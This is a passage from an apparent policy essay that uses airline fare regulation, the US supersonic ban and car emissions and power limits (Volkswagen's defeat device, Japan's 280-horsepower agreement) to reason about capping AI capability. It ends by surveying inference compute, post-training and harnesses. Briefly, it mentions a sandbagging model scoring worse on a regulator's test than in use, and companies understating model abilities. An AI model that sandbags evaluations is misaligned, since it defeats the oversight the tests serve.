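### Why higher fares emptied the planes

The *load factor* is the share of an aircraft's seats that paying passengers fill. Suppose a flight on a 150-seat aircraft costs 6,000 however many people are on board. At a fixed fare of 100, the flight breaks even with 60 passengers, a load factor of 40%. If the Board raises the fare to 120, a flight with 60 passengers makes a profit of 1,200. Airlines respond by adding flights, which mostly take passengers from existing flights. They can keep adding flights until each carries only 50 passengers, a load factor of 33%, and makes no profit.

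According to Borenstein and Rose, the economists Douglas and Miller made this argument in 1974. In their view, a regulator that sets fares mainly determines how many seats are empty and has little control over profits. Alfred Kahn, who later chaired the Board, had written in 1971 that if price cannot fall to cost, competition "will tend to raise cost to the level of price".

How much of the profit disappears depends on how hard the airlines compete. Suppose two airlines serve a route with 1,200 passengers a day, and each airline's share of passengers equals its share of flights. At a fare of 100, each does best with 5 flights a day. The planes are 80% full and each airline makes 30,000. If the fare rises to 120, each would make 42,000 if neither changed its schedule, but either could make about 500 more by adding a sixth flight. Once both do, the planes are 67% full and each airline makes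 36,000. The extra flights use up half the gain from the higher fare.

Airlines at the time seem to have faced harsher competition than that. Several studies found that an airline with most of the flights on a route got an even larger share of the passengers. Suppose shares depend on the square of the number of flights, so that an airline with 60% of the flights carries 69% of the passengers. Competition between two airlines is then enough to eliminate all profit. At a fare of 100, they fly a combined 20 flights a day with planes 40% full, and raising the fare to 120 leads them to fly 24 flights a day with planes 33% full.

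The record fits this mechanism well. Load factors were lower on routes with more competitors and on longer routes, where fares were furthest above cost. When the Board raised fares to restore profits, airlines added flights, load factors fell and average costs rose, a pattern that became known as the "ratchet effect". By the early 1970s the average load factor was below 50% for the first time since the Board took charge.

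Passengers got some benefit from the money, since frequent flights are convenient and an empty seat next to you is pleasant. Except on fairly short monopoly routes, however, planes seem to have been emptier than travellers would have chosen, given reasonable estimates of what their time was worth. Some of the money also went to employees. Pilots in particular won a good share of the savings from larger and faster aircraft. Estimates based on how pay changed after 1978 put the gain for employees in general at a modest 10 to 15% of wages.

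### How the Board came to regulate service

A regulator that fixes prices soon has to regulate service too. The Board required connecting flights on many of the routes it awarded, which limited competition from nonstop service. It also restricted first-class and sleeper seating, or made airlines charge extra for it. Airlines remained largely free to choose their seat spacing, food and entertainment. The most expensive form of competition was over flight schedules, which the law barred the Board from restricting.

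In an investigation from 1970 to 1974, the Board tried to deal with schedules indirectly. It adopted a formula that set fares by distance, using the industry's costs, a 12% return on investment and a target load factor of 55%. With this target, fares would no longer rise to pay for emptier planes. In the example, 55% of 150 seats is 82.5 passengers, so the fare for a flight costing 6,000 would be about 73. An airline that still carried 60 people would lose about 1,600 per flight.

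### Routes the Board did not control

The Board had no power over flights that stayed within one state, such as those of Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only in California. In 1965 Pacific Southwest charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco in a modern turboprop. The lowest fare between Boston and Washington, only 59 miles farther apart, was $24.65. Planes on California's unregulated routes were more than 71% full between 1960 and 1965, over 15 percentage points above the average for the national airlines on regulated routes.

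But Los Angeles to San Francisco was the largest air market in the world at the time, and it is easier to fill planes on a busy route. The economist Theodore Keeler tried to allow for such differences. He adjusted the national airlines' costs to reflect how Pacific Southwest operated, then calculated the fare that would cover a flight's costs and a normal return on capital. His estimates were within about 3% of actual fares on the unregulated routes. On regulated routes in 1968, actual fares were between 20% and nearly 100% above his estimates, and the gap generally widened with distance.

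A Senate subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to check this work. GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, published in 1977, reproduced Keeler's results, replaced some of his statistical methods and extended the estimates to 1969–74. Over those years, actual fares were on average 22 to 52% above what less regulated airlines would have charged, depending on the year. Passengers could have saved about $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. The savings would have come from putting more seats on each aircraft, filling more of them, flying each aircraft more hours a year and using more efficient models.

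GAO presented these figures as rough estimates. The method is weakest on long routes, where the estimated overcharge was largest, because fares within California could not show what an unregulated coast-to-coast fare would be. GAO also warned that passengers would have more crowded flights and perhaps fewer flights on some routes.

Fewer flights were not inevitable, though. Pacific Southwest, Air California and, from 1971, Southwest Airlines in Texas competed with regulated airlines on some routes, using the same or similar aircraft. According to GAO, they often offered lower fares and more frequent service. Low fares attract more travellers, so airlines can add flights without leaving more seats empty.

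### What happened when fares were freed

The Board began to allow discounts in 1976. In October 1978 Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act, which phased out the Board's powers by 1983 and the Board itself by 1985. Airlines moved from competing on service to competing on price, and service got worse in many ways. By 2011 domestic planes were 83% full.

Fuller planes are stronger evidence of deregulation's effect than falling fares. After inflation, the average price of flying a mile fell by 2.0% a year in the decade after deregulation, but it had fallen by 2.1% a year in the decade before. The share of seats filled had been falling before deregulation and rose after it, as one would expect if fixed fares had been keeping seats empty. Some of the rise probably came from better software for forecasting demand and pricing seats, which airlines had much more reason to develop once they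 could set their own fares.

Another calculation by Borenstein and Rose shows how much the empty seats mattered. In 2011, fares were about 26% lower than an updated version of the Board's formula would have set them, a benefit to travellers of around $31 billion that year. But the formula still assumed planes were 55% full. If it had assumed 83%, its fares would have been 27% lower, and the whole benefit would have disappeared. This counts against deregulation only if planes would have filled up under the Board anyway. If fixed fares kept them empty, most of what travellers gained came from fuller planes.

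### Did price competition make flying less safe?

*Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) found that airline safety improved on virtually every measure after deregulation. Many people had feared that airlines competing on price would save money on safety, which passengers can't inspect before they buy a ticket. The accident rate per flight fell by 54% between the decade before deregulation and the decade after, in line with the trend since 1955. Accidents that began with an equipment failure, the kind that cuts to maintenance should make more common, fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, but four years were too few to tell whether that was chance.

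D. Mark Kennet studied maintenance directly in work he published in 1993. An earlier version, which Rose summarises, used the complete histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the engines went longer between workshop visits but were no more likely to shut down. Airlines may have stopped doing maintenance that had little effect. However, 42 engines are a small sample, and an engine shutdown is only one of many things that can go wrong on a flight.

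New airlines had a worse safety record than established ones. From 1979 to 1986, the risk of death per flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines. The second figure is based on only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline.

There is better evidence that an airline's own finances affect its safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating profit. She used the earlier year's profit because accidents are expensive, so low profit in the same year could be partly a result of the crashes. She also adjusted for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience and the general improvement in safety over time.

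An airline whose operating margin rose from 5% to 10% of revenue could expect about 5% fewer accidents the next year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest among small and mid-sized airlines and may not have existed for the very largest, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or faced closer inspection. The estimate for fatal accidents is less certain because the average airline had one only about every six years.

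By contrast, a later analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their results were far above or far below their recent performance, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% by which results differed from the airline's profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Perhaps managers are most tempted to save a little on safety when their airline is just short of its goal, even if they don't see it that way. Both findings can be true, since the earlier one concerns how profitable an airline is and this one concerns how close it is to its goal.

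Fixed fares did little to raise profits, because airlines spent the money on extra flights, so the fares may not have improved safety even if higher profits do. Rose therefore says that her result is not an argument for or against deregulation. Judging deregulation would also require knowing how it changed profits and whether airlines had been spending too little or too much on safety before.

A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulated safety throughout. It certified aircraft, pilots, mechanics and airports whether or not the Board controlled an airline's fares, and Congress did not change those powers in 1978. When fares fell, airlines still could not legally cut maintenance below what the FAA required. Enforcement still mattered, because a company's willingness to comply depends on the cost of compliance, the chance of being caught and the penalty.

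Borenstein and Rose find little evidence of significant interaction between economic and safety regulation in the airline industry. This is good evidence about price competition under a strong safety regulator, but it can't show how the same competition would have affected safety without one.

High fares also made travel more dangerous by keeping some people in their cars. One study estimated that deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year by moving travellers from cars to planes. Rose thought such a large shift was implausible, but calculated that even a fifth of it would save more than 300 lives a year. That was more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the previous ten years.

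### A ceiling on speed

The ban on supersonic flight is a closer parallel to a capability cap, because it limits what the product can do. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that reach the ground as a loud boom. Since 1973, US rules have prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the country without special permission, which the FAA grants only for research and testing.

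Airliners now cruise at about 85% of the speed of sound, roughly as fast as the jets of the 1960s. Makers have instead reduced fuel use, noise and the cost per seat, and built aircraft that can fly much farther. The ban on supersonic flight over land probably explains only a small part of this. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, before the ban. Concorde, its British-French rival, could fly supersonically over the ocean, but airlines bought very few of them.

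In 2001 Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below Mach 1 and so would have been legal everywhere. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, and in 2002 Boeing dropped the design in favour of the slower, more efficient aircraft that became the 787. If airlines would not pay for the last 10 or 15% of legal speed, the ban on supersonic flight can't have been what stopped most makers from going faster. It constrained only the few companies that wanted to build supersonic aircraft.

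The ban also limited speed, although its purpose was to protect people from sonic booms. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency had no objection to speed itself in 1973. It chose a speed limit because researchers could not say how strong a boom was acceptable and the technology to monitor and control booms was too limited. A company that designed a quieter supersonic aircraft still could not sell supersonic flights across the country, so it had little commercial reason to design one. Much of the research on quiet supersonic flight has been public. Comoglio (2026) reports in *NASA X-59 Reaches Mach 1.53 in First Year of Flight Testing* that NASA's quiet supersonic test aircraft had made 41 flights by late October and was moving towards tests of its sound.

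On July 2, 2026, the FAA proposed limiting the sonic boom instead of the speed, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). An aircraft could fly at any speed as long as the pressure from its boom did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface. Operators would have to show by measurement, modelling or some other method that they could meet the limit, but would not need permission for each flight. One way to try to meet it is "Mach cutoff", in which an aircraft flies at a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American company, has already achieved this with its test jet, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026).

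The repeal was not final in early December 2026. The FAA allowed 45 days for public comments on its proposal, and a June 2025 executive order gives it until June 6, 2027 to finalise noise standards. A bill to end the ban had passed the House by June, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026).

Even a prompt repeal of the speed limit would not bring supersonic airliners soon. Boom had a 2029 target for its Overture airliner, but United Airlines' chief executive said in October that it would take longer (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). Boom also intends to use the core of Overture's engine in a 42-megawatt turbine for AI data centres, so some of its engineering could earn money before the airliner flies.

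### Fixed prices and free prices

Fare regulation let airlines compete on quality but not on price. A capability cap would fix only one aspect of quality, and AI companies could still cut their prices. The load factors of the early 1970s are therefore a poor forecast of how much a cap would make AI companies spend on service.

The years after 1978 are a better guide because airlines could then set their own fares, while the supersonic ban kept them all to about the same speed. 47 new airlines had entered the market by 1984. Most did not last, and only seven of the airlines that had started interstate service by then were still flying in 1990.

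The established airlines looked for ways to avoid competing on price alone. American Airlines introduced the first frequent-flyer programme, and others quickly followed. These programmes discourage switching, since a traveller who spreads trips over several airlines earns fewer rewards. They work especially well on business travellers, because the employer usually pays for the ticket while the employee keeps the points. Airlines made similar offers to travel agents, who could steer customers towards the airline that rewarded them best.

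## Car makers under emissions, fuel-economy and power limits

Since the 1970s, governments have limited how much fuel cars use and what comes out of the exhaust. Car makers have still decided how fast, heavy and comfortable their cars should be and, unlike the regulated airlines, have set their own prices. This makes them more like AI companies under a capability cap than the airlines were.

Car makers have met standards by building cleaner cars, by redesigning cars so that looser limits applied, and by building cars that were clean only during the official test. Most of these standards cover things that buyers care about only somewhat, whereas a capability cap would limit what many AI customers want most. The closest match to such a cap is a Japanese agreement to limit engine power.

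### Where the efficiency gains went

The United States introduced its Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975. They set a minimum average miles per gallon for the new vehicles each company sells, so a maker can offer an inefficient model if it also sells enough efficient ones. The requirement for cars rose substantially between 1978 and 1990, then stayed the same for about twenty years.

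Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, asked how much of the industry's technical progress went into fuel economy. He used data on nearly every model sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006 and estimated how far a vehicle could travel on a gallon, given its weight and engine. His main equation for cars is roughly

ln(mpg) = *T* − 0.42 ln(weight) − 0.26 ln(horsepower) − 0.05 ln(torque) + other terms,

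where torque is the engine's turning force and *T* is a separate number for each year. If *T* rises, a car of the same weight and power goes further on a gallon. A car that is 10% lighter gets about 4% more miles per gallon, and one with 10% less horsepower gets nearly 3% more.

Fuel economy rose by 15% between 1980 and 2006, but it could have risen by nearly 60% if weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels. Over that period, the average car for sale went from 111 horsepower to 247 and became 14% heavier, and its estimated time to reach 60 miles per hour fell from about 13 seconds to 8. Knittel estimates that these cars got about 19% fewer miles per gallon than they could have because of the added power, and about 5% fewer because of the added weight.

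Progress was fastest while the standards were rising. Technology improved cars' fuel economy by about 3.7% a year from 1980 to 1985, but by only about 1.5% a year from 1990 to 2006. Petrol was also expensive in the early 1980s, so the standards weren't the only cause. By 2004 the price of petrol had fallen 30% after inflation, and buyers had less reason to pay for fuel economy.

Engineers could use the same improvement to make a car more fuel-efficient or more powerful, and once the standard stopped rising they mostly chose power. Makers could have reversed that choice fairly easily. Knittel calculated that they could reach an average of 35 miles per gallon by 2020 by giving up less than a quarter of the weight and power they had added since 1980, if technology kept improving at its average rate. Similarly, AI developers can use a better algorithm to make a stronger model or to run an equally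 good one more cheaply.

### Trucks that replaced cars

CAFE set a looser standard for light trucks, a category that includes pickups, vans and most sport utility vehicles. Vehicles with a gross weight above 8,500 pounds were exempt. A company that found the car standard hard to meet could therefore sell more trucks, or modify a car to qualify as a truck, as Subaru did by raising its 2005 Outback slightly.

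Light trucks grew from about 20% of sales in 1980 to over 51% in 2004. Over the same period, average fuel economy rose by 19.8% for new cars and 15.7% for new light trucks, but by less than 6.5% for all new vehicles combined. The shift toward trucks can explain the difference. Suppose cars started at 24 miles per gallon and trucks at 18. With trucks at 20% of sales, the combined average is 22.5, calculated from the average fuel used per mile. After the improvements, cars get 28.8 and trucks 20.8, but with trucks at 51% of sales the average is only 24.1, a rise of 7%.

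The standard for cars rose until 1990, but Knittel notes that the shift to trucks left the average standard, weighted by sales, about where it had been in 1983. Many people would have bought trucks anyway, because petrol was cheap and tastes were changing, so the looser standard for trucks was only one cause of the shift. But a company whose customers moved from cars to trucks had an easier target to meet.

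### Added weight in Japan

Japan's rules give clearer evidence of deliberate redesign, because they set fuel-economy targets by weight class. Suppose cars under 1,250 kilograms must travel 16 kilometres per litre, and cars at or above that weight must travel 13. A 1,240-kilogram car that gets 14 fails, but it passes if its maker adds 10 kilograms, even though it then burns slightly more fuel.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for such cars using *bunching analysis*. If weight had no effect on a car's target, the number of cars should change smoothly with weight. An unusually large number just past a threshold, where the target drops, suggests that makers added weight to get there. The size of the bunch gives an estimate of how many cars they altered and by how much.

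The data covered ten years and two rule changes and showed significant bunching around the thresholds, according to E2e, an energy-efficiency research group. Ito and Sallee also showed how makers responded to a new government subsidy for cars that beat their target, by comparing cars sold in 2008 with those sold in 2012, after the subsidy began. The subsidy gave makers a new reason to change a car's weight, its fuel economy or both.

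An earlier draft by Ito and Sallee found that 10% of vehicles bunched at the thresholds. It estimated that the fuel-economy rule cost society $1,500 for each car whose weight its maker had altered, mostly because heavier cars are more dangerous to other people. The total for the whole Japanese market was $700 million a year, which implies about 470,000 altered cars a year.

Any limit with a sharp threshold can give companies a reason to stay just under it. Chip makers have already designed AI chips to fit just under US export limits, and a company that faced a ceiling on training compute would have the same incentive.

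### Cars that were clean only during the test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog and fine particles. Equipment to remove them uses extra fuel or a urea fluid that owners have to refill. Drivers notice fuel bills and refills but can't see NOx, so a maker can please them by setting the equipment to remove less of it.

Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software on certain diesel vehicles that detected an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx. The US Clean Air Act prohibits such software, known as a *defeat device*.

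Outside researchers found the first signs in 2014. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that a team at West Virginia University, working with the research organisation International Council on Clean Transportation, measured high NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesels in real use. Emissions were high in both older cars and newer ones with a different exhaust-cleaning system. Regulators demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted what it had done. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a formal notice of violation on September 18, 2015.

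*Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health* (Barrett, Speth and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the excess emissions from 2008 to 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States, with a 95% confidence range of 10 to 150, and a social cost of about $450 million. It estimated that bringing every affected car into compliance by the end of 2016 would avoid about 130 further early deaths, because the cars would otherwise stay on the road for years. The estimates exclude Europe, where Volkswagen sold far more of these diesels.

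A company can exploit a test without secret software, by tuning a car for the test's particular speeds and temperatures or by preparing the test vehicle in ways that the rules fail to forbid. In *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, Reynaert (2020) used data on the car market from 1998 to 2011 to study how makers responded to a European Union standard for carbon dioxide. Reynaert says the standard aimed to cut emissions from passenger cars by 18%.

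Official emission ratings fell by 14%. Companies achieved this partly with better technology and partly by gaming the tests, while making little use of smaller cars or a different mix of sales. The standard missed its target for actual emissions. (The EU also set looser targets for makers of heavier cars, which weakened the reason to make cars smaller.)

A small increase in the gap between test and road emissions can cancel much of an official improvement. Suppose a car's rating falls by 14%, from 160 grams per kilometre to about 138. If its road emissions were 10% above the rating before and are 20% above it afterwards, they fall by only 6%, from 176 grams to about 165. More than half the reported improvement exists only in the test, although the car is still cleaner than the one it replaced.

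A regulator that caps capability by test score would face the opposite problem from the EPA, because a sandbagging model does worse in the test than in use. In both cases the regulator needs evidence from outside the official test. Volkswagen's software helped its cars pass the laboratory test for years, and researchers exposed it by measuring the cars' emissions in ordinary use.

### Did lighter cars cost lives?

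The longest-running dispute over CAFE is about safety. Critics argue that makers meet the standard by building lighter cars, which protect their occupants less well. In 2002 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, largely agreed. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, reports that most of the committee's members accepted an estimate that 1,300 to 2,600 more people died in 1993 than would have died if vehicles had kept their average size and weight of 1976.

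Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, dissented, arguing that nobody could yet measure the effect of vehicle weight on safety with reasonable certainty, and that the link between fuel economy and safety was weaker still. The majority's estimate also covers all the deaths in 1993 that resulted from vehicles having become smaller and lighter, whatever the reason for the change. NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities* reports that average weight fell from 4,060 pounds in 1975 to 3,228 in 1980, and suggests that rising petrol prices and CAFE were both likely causes. Even if the majority's estimate is right, the standard may have caused only some of the deaths.

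*Effect of Fuel Economy*, a re-examination from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, questions some of the early evidence against CAFE. An influential study by Robert Crandall and John Graham had related car weight to road deaths over a series of years, but only four, 1978 to 1981, came after the standards took effect. New cars are a small share of the traffic in any one year, so four years of slightly lighter new cars could provide little evidence of how the weight of all vehicles on the road affects deaths.

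The critics' argument also leaves out the danger that a vehicle's weight poses to people in other vehicles. *Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) estimated this danger from police records of 4.8 million collisions in eight states. It compared people in vehicles of the same weight who were hit by vehicles of different weights. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 40 to 50%, and three different methods gave similar answers. Drivers do not pay for the danger they impose on others, and the paper estimated that a petrol tax of 97 cents a gallon would be needed to cover the total cost, about $136 billion a year.

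If weight protects the people inside a vehicle and endangers the people outside it, a standard's effect on safety depends on which vehicles become lighter. Suppose two cars of equal weight collide, and that adding 1,000 pounds to the other car would raise your risk by 45%, while adding it to your own would cut your risk by 20%.

| Change in the two cars' weights | Average weight | Change in expected deaths |
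|---|---|---|
| Both lose 500 pounds | Falls by 500 pounds | 7% fewer |
| One loses 1,000 pounds, the other stays the same | Falls by 500 pounds | 3% fewer |
| One loses 1,000 pounds, the other gains 1,000 | No change | 18% more |

In this example, fewer people die when the average vehicle weight falls, but more die when weights vary more widely. CAFE may have caused both changes in weight, since it pushed makers to build lighter cars while the looser truck category made it easier to sell heavy vehicles.

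Bento, Gillingham and Roth (2017), in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion*, tried to measure whether CAFE standards affected deaths more by widening the spread of vehicle weights or by lowering the average weight. They used unconditional quantile regression, which estimates the change in weight separately for light, middling and heavy vehicles, while an ordinary regression would give only the change in the average. An early version of the work used 17 million collision records, according to Kantz's account of a 2015 seminar. They found that the standards widened the spread of weights, but the fall in average weight had a larger effect, so on balance the standards reduced deaths.

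Mark Jacobsen reached a less favourable result in *Fuel Economy and Safety*. His model separates how well each type of vehicle protects its occupants, how much it endangers others, and how safely its drivers behave. Driver behaviour matters because, as Jacobsen explains in ACCESS Magazine, drivers choose their vehicles. If careful people prefer minivans, for example, accident records will make minivans look safer than they are. He estimated that, under the US rules of the time, each additional mile per gallon in the standard would cause 149 more deaths a year.

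Bento and colleagues estimate how the standards have changed vehicle weights, while Jacobsen estimates what a further increase would do by changing which types of vehicle people drive. It is therefore possible that CAFE saved lives overall and that tightening it in the same form would have increased deaths. The later studies weaken the 2002 estimate as an argument against fuel-economy standards in general, because they count the danger that heavy vehicles pose to other people. They also show that a standard can push makers towards a more dangerous mix of vehicles if its vehicle categories are badly defined.

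### Japan's 280-horsepower agreement

Japan's car makers once chose to limit top speed, a headline measure of performance. In the mid-1970s the police and government were worried about *bosozoku*, street gangs that sped around on motorcycles and in cars. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association suggested that makers end their speedometer scales at 180 kilometres an hour and fit a device to cut off fuel at that speed, according to The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008).

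Around 1989 the makers also agreed that no car for the Japanese market would have more than 280 PS (276 horsepower). The agreement was not legally binding, and Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman’s Agreement Explained* says it applied "on paper at least". Nissan lists its 1989 Skyline GT-R, one of the fastest Japanese cars of its day, at exactly 280 PS.

The car was probably more powerful than that. In Jalopnik's *I Took My Nissan Skyline GT-R To A Dyno*, the journalist Doug DeMuro had his own car tested on a dynamometer, which measures power at the wheels. It showed 281 horsepower three times in a row. Some power is lost between the engine and the wheels, so he estimated the engine's output at about 320. His car was old and had a replacement exhaust, but the dealer who sold it to him said unmodified examples usually gave about the same result.

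DeMuro also found that Mitsubishi advertised one version of its 3000GT with 320 horsepower in the United States and 276 in Japan, although the two cars had the same engine and transmission. The discrepancy was clear without measuring either car. The makers had limited the horsepower they advertised in Japan more than the horsepower of the cars they sold there. The speed limiter was a stronger control because it restricted the car itself.

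Nissan redesigned the GT-R twice in the 1990s. It changed the suspension, gearbox, four-wheel-drive system and parts of the engine, but the official power figure stayed at 276 horsepower (280 PS). Some of these changes may have come from competition shifting to features other than power, but sports-car makers elsewhere improved the same things without a power limit. Some people in Japan complained that the agreement held back brakes, suspension and chassis, because makers designed the whole car around 280 PS. If they were right, power and handling were complements, and a real limit on power reduced the effort that went into handling.

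In July 2004 the association's former chairman, Itaru Koeda, said it had found no relationship between speed and road deaths and called for an end to the agreement, according to The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*. That October Honda launched a new 300-horsepower version of its Legend saloon, also promoting its new four-wheel-drive system, lighter body and night vision to detect pedestrians (Honda, 2004). Honda did not give up other features to offer more power, though one car can't settle the matter, especially as Honda must have designed much of it before the agreement ended.

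The GT-R suggests a problem with caps that rely on companies' own figures. Enthusiasts learned that the car's official power figure was too low, so the hidden power could still help sell it. An AI company that understated its model's abilities to a regulator could benefit in the same way, because customers would discover those abilities by using the model.

### When the standards reduced harm

Despite these evasions, new cars emit far less pollution than those of the 1960s. The Volkswagen case is evidence that NOx limits save lives when makers obey them, because repairing the cars to meet the limit would prevent deaths. Displaced harm has to be subtracted from such benefits. Bento and colleagues conclude that CAFE's benefits exceeded its costs, even assuming that buyers already fully value fuel savings when they choose a car. Reynaert concludes that the EU standard's costs exceeded its benefits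 in the years he studied.

The EU result depended heavily on enforcement. In Reynaert's economic model, if official tests had matched real driving more closely, companies would have had to adopt costlier technology. Prices would have risen further, and both buyers and makers would have lost more. But emissions would also have fallen much further, enough to make the policy worthwhile overall. A weak test therefore benefits makers and can benefit buyers, while everyone else bears the harm from the extra pollution. Reynaert attributes the weak enforcement to EU politics.

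Jacobsen also found that two other designs for the US standard could fully offset the additional deaths he had estimated, and one of them was due to take effect the following year. By then the United States was moving to targets based on a vehicle's *footprint*, the area between its wheels. Makers gain less from shrinking their cars under such a rule, because smaller cars get tougher targets. But the rule also rewards makers for enlarging cars, much as Japan's rewarded them for adding weight. A smooth scale would prevent bunching at thresholds, because a few extra kilograms or centimetres would ease the target only slightly, but it would still reward some increase in size.

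A regulator could remove that reward by giving every car the same target whatever its size. Makers of large cars would then face much higher costs than makers of small ones, unless companies could trade credits earned by beating the target. In Ito and Sallee's theoretical model, weight-based targets can therefore have benefits as well as costs.

Even a well-enforced standard can shift harm onto other people if makers turn to features that endanger them. Added weight does this because it protects the driver at other people's risk, while a quieter cabin or a better seat does not. A government could respond without restricting weight directly by charging drivers for the danger they create, which Anderson and Auffhammer put at 97 cents a gallon. Under a capability cap, a regulator would likewise have to ask whether each feature companies turned to could harm people, and whether those people had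 any say in the purchase.

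## Getting more from a capped model

A company under a cap would still want to get more useful work out of the models it is allowed to build. It could change the model itself, or change only how long the model runs or what software surrounds it. What the regulator measures would determine which of these methods the cap limits.

| Way to improve results | Does a ceiling on training compute limit it? | Does a ceiling on measured capability limit it? | Does approval before release limit it? |
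|---|---|---|---|
| More computation per answer | No | If testers allow as much computation as customers can buy | Only if the approval sets usage limits |
| Better post-training | Barely, since it can need little compute | If testers repeat the test afterwards | If each updated version needs approval |
| Better tools and software around the model | No | If testers use the best software available | Not what customers add later |
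| Many agents working together | No | If the test includes teams | Not what customers add later |
| Specialised models | Not if they are small | Not if the score averages many fields | If the law covers narrow models |
| More efficient training algorithms | No | Yes | Yes |

A limit on the rate of improvement would rely on the same tests as a capability ceiling, so it would have the same gaps. Requiring companies to reserve a minimum share of compute for outside customers would slow work that needs large experiments. But the AI Futures Project expects that even if that share were 100%, a company's staff would keep making inference more efficient.

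### More computation for each answer

A model does better on many hard problems if it can work longer, try several approaches and check its results. Developers measure this work in *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six models with much larger token budgets than tests usually allow. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Nearly doubling an already large budget on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points. Gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

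Users might not get all of this benefit. In half the runs, the model learned whether each answer was right and could try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, it gained 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any of the model's answers was correct. A programmer can often run the code to see which attempt works, but a patient with five different diagnoses can't tell which to believe. Where people can check the result, longer work adds the kind of capability a cap is meant to limit, because the system solves problems it couldn't solve before.

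Giving an agent more tokens also gets expensive. *When Agents Slow Down*, a 2026 paper that followed four agent systems up to 100 million tokens, found that solutions kept improving but each further gain required multiplying the budget. At the largest budgets, starting over helped more than letting the same agent continue. If each step up in quality takes ten times the tokens, a $2 task costs $20 after one step and $200 after two. Few people would pay $200 for routine work, though a bank or a drug company might. AI companies with equally capable models could still sell better results to customers who pay more, and a company with spare chips could sell more of these results.

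In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the industry's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute had grown 2.6-fold.

### Post-training and the software around a model

OpenAI introduced the first *reasoning model*, o1, in 2024, using extra post-training to teach it to work through a problem before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that getting the same scores on three maths and science tests without this extra training would have taken roughly ten times as much pre-training. The extra training had probably increased the compute used by less than 20%. For one family of models, the training and the longer answers it made possible contributed about equally to the improvement. These are rough estimates, and reasoning hardly helped on about a tenth of the tests Epoch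 examined.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capability index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change came roughly when reasoning models arrived. A cap would clearly be meant to limit gains like these, but a ceiling on pre-training compute would have done little to stop them. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around training compute would miss such gains. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

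A company can also improve the *harness*, the software that controls what the model sees, runs its tools, checks its output and triggers retries. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard harness. Removing software can also help. The web company Vercel raised its agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to 2.

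The harness may matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found a 20-point spread between harnesses for an older Claude model but only about 4 points for two newer ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) tested three recent open models in three harnesses and found that the choice of harness mainly affected cost. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

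A better harness can let the whole system do more, including more harm, without changing the model. Customers and other software companies can build harnesses too, so a rule that binds only the model's developer could not prevent these gains.

### Teams of agents

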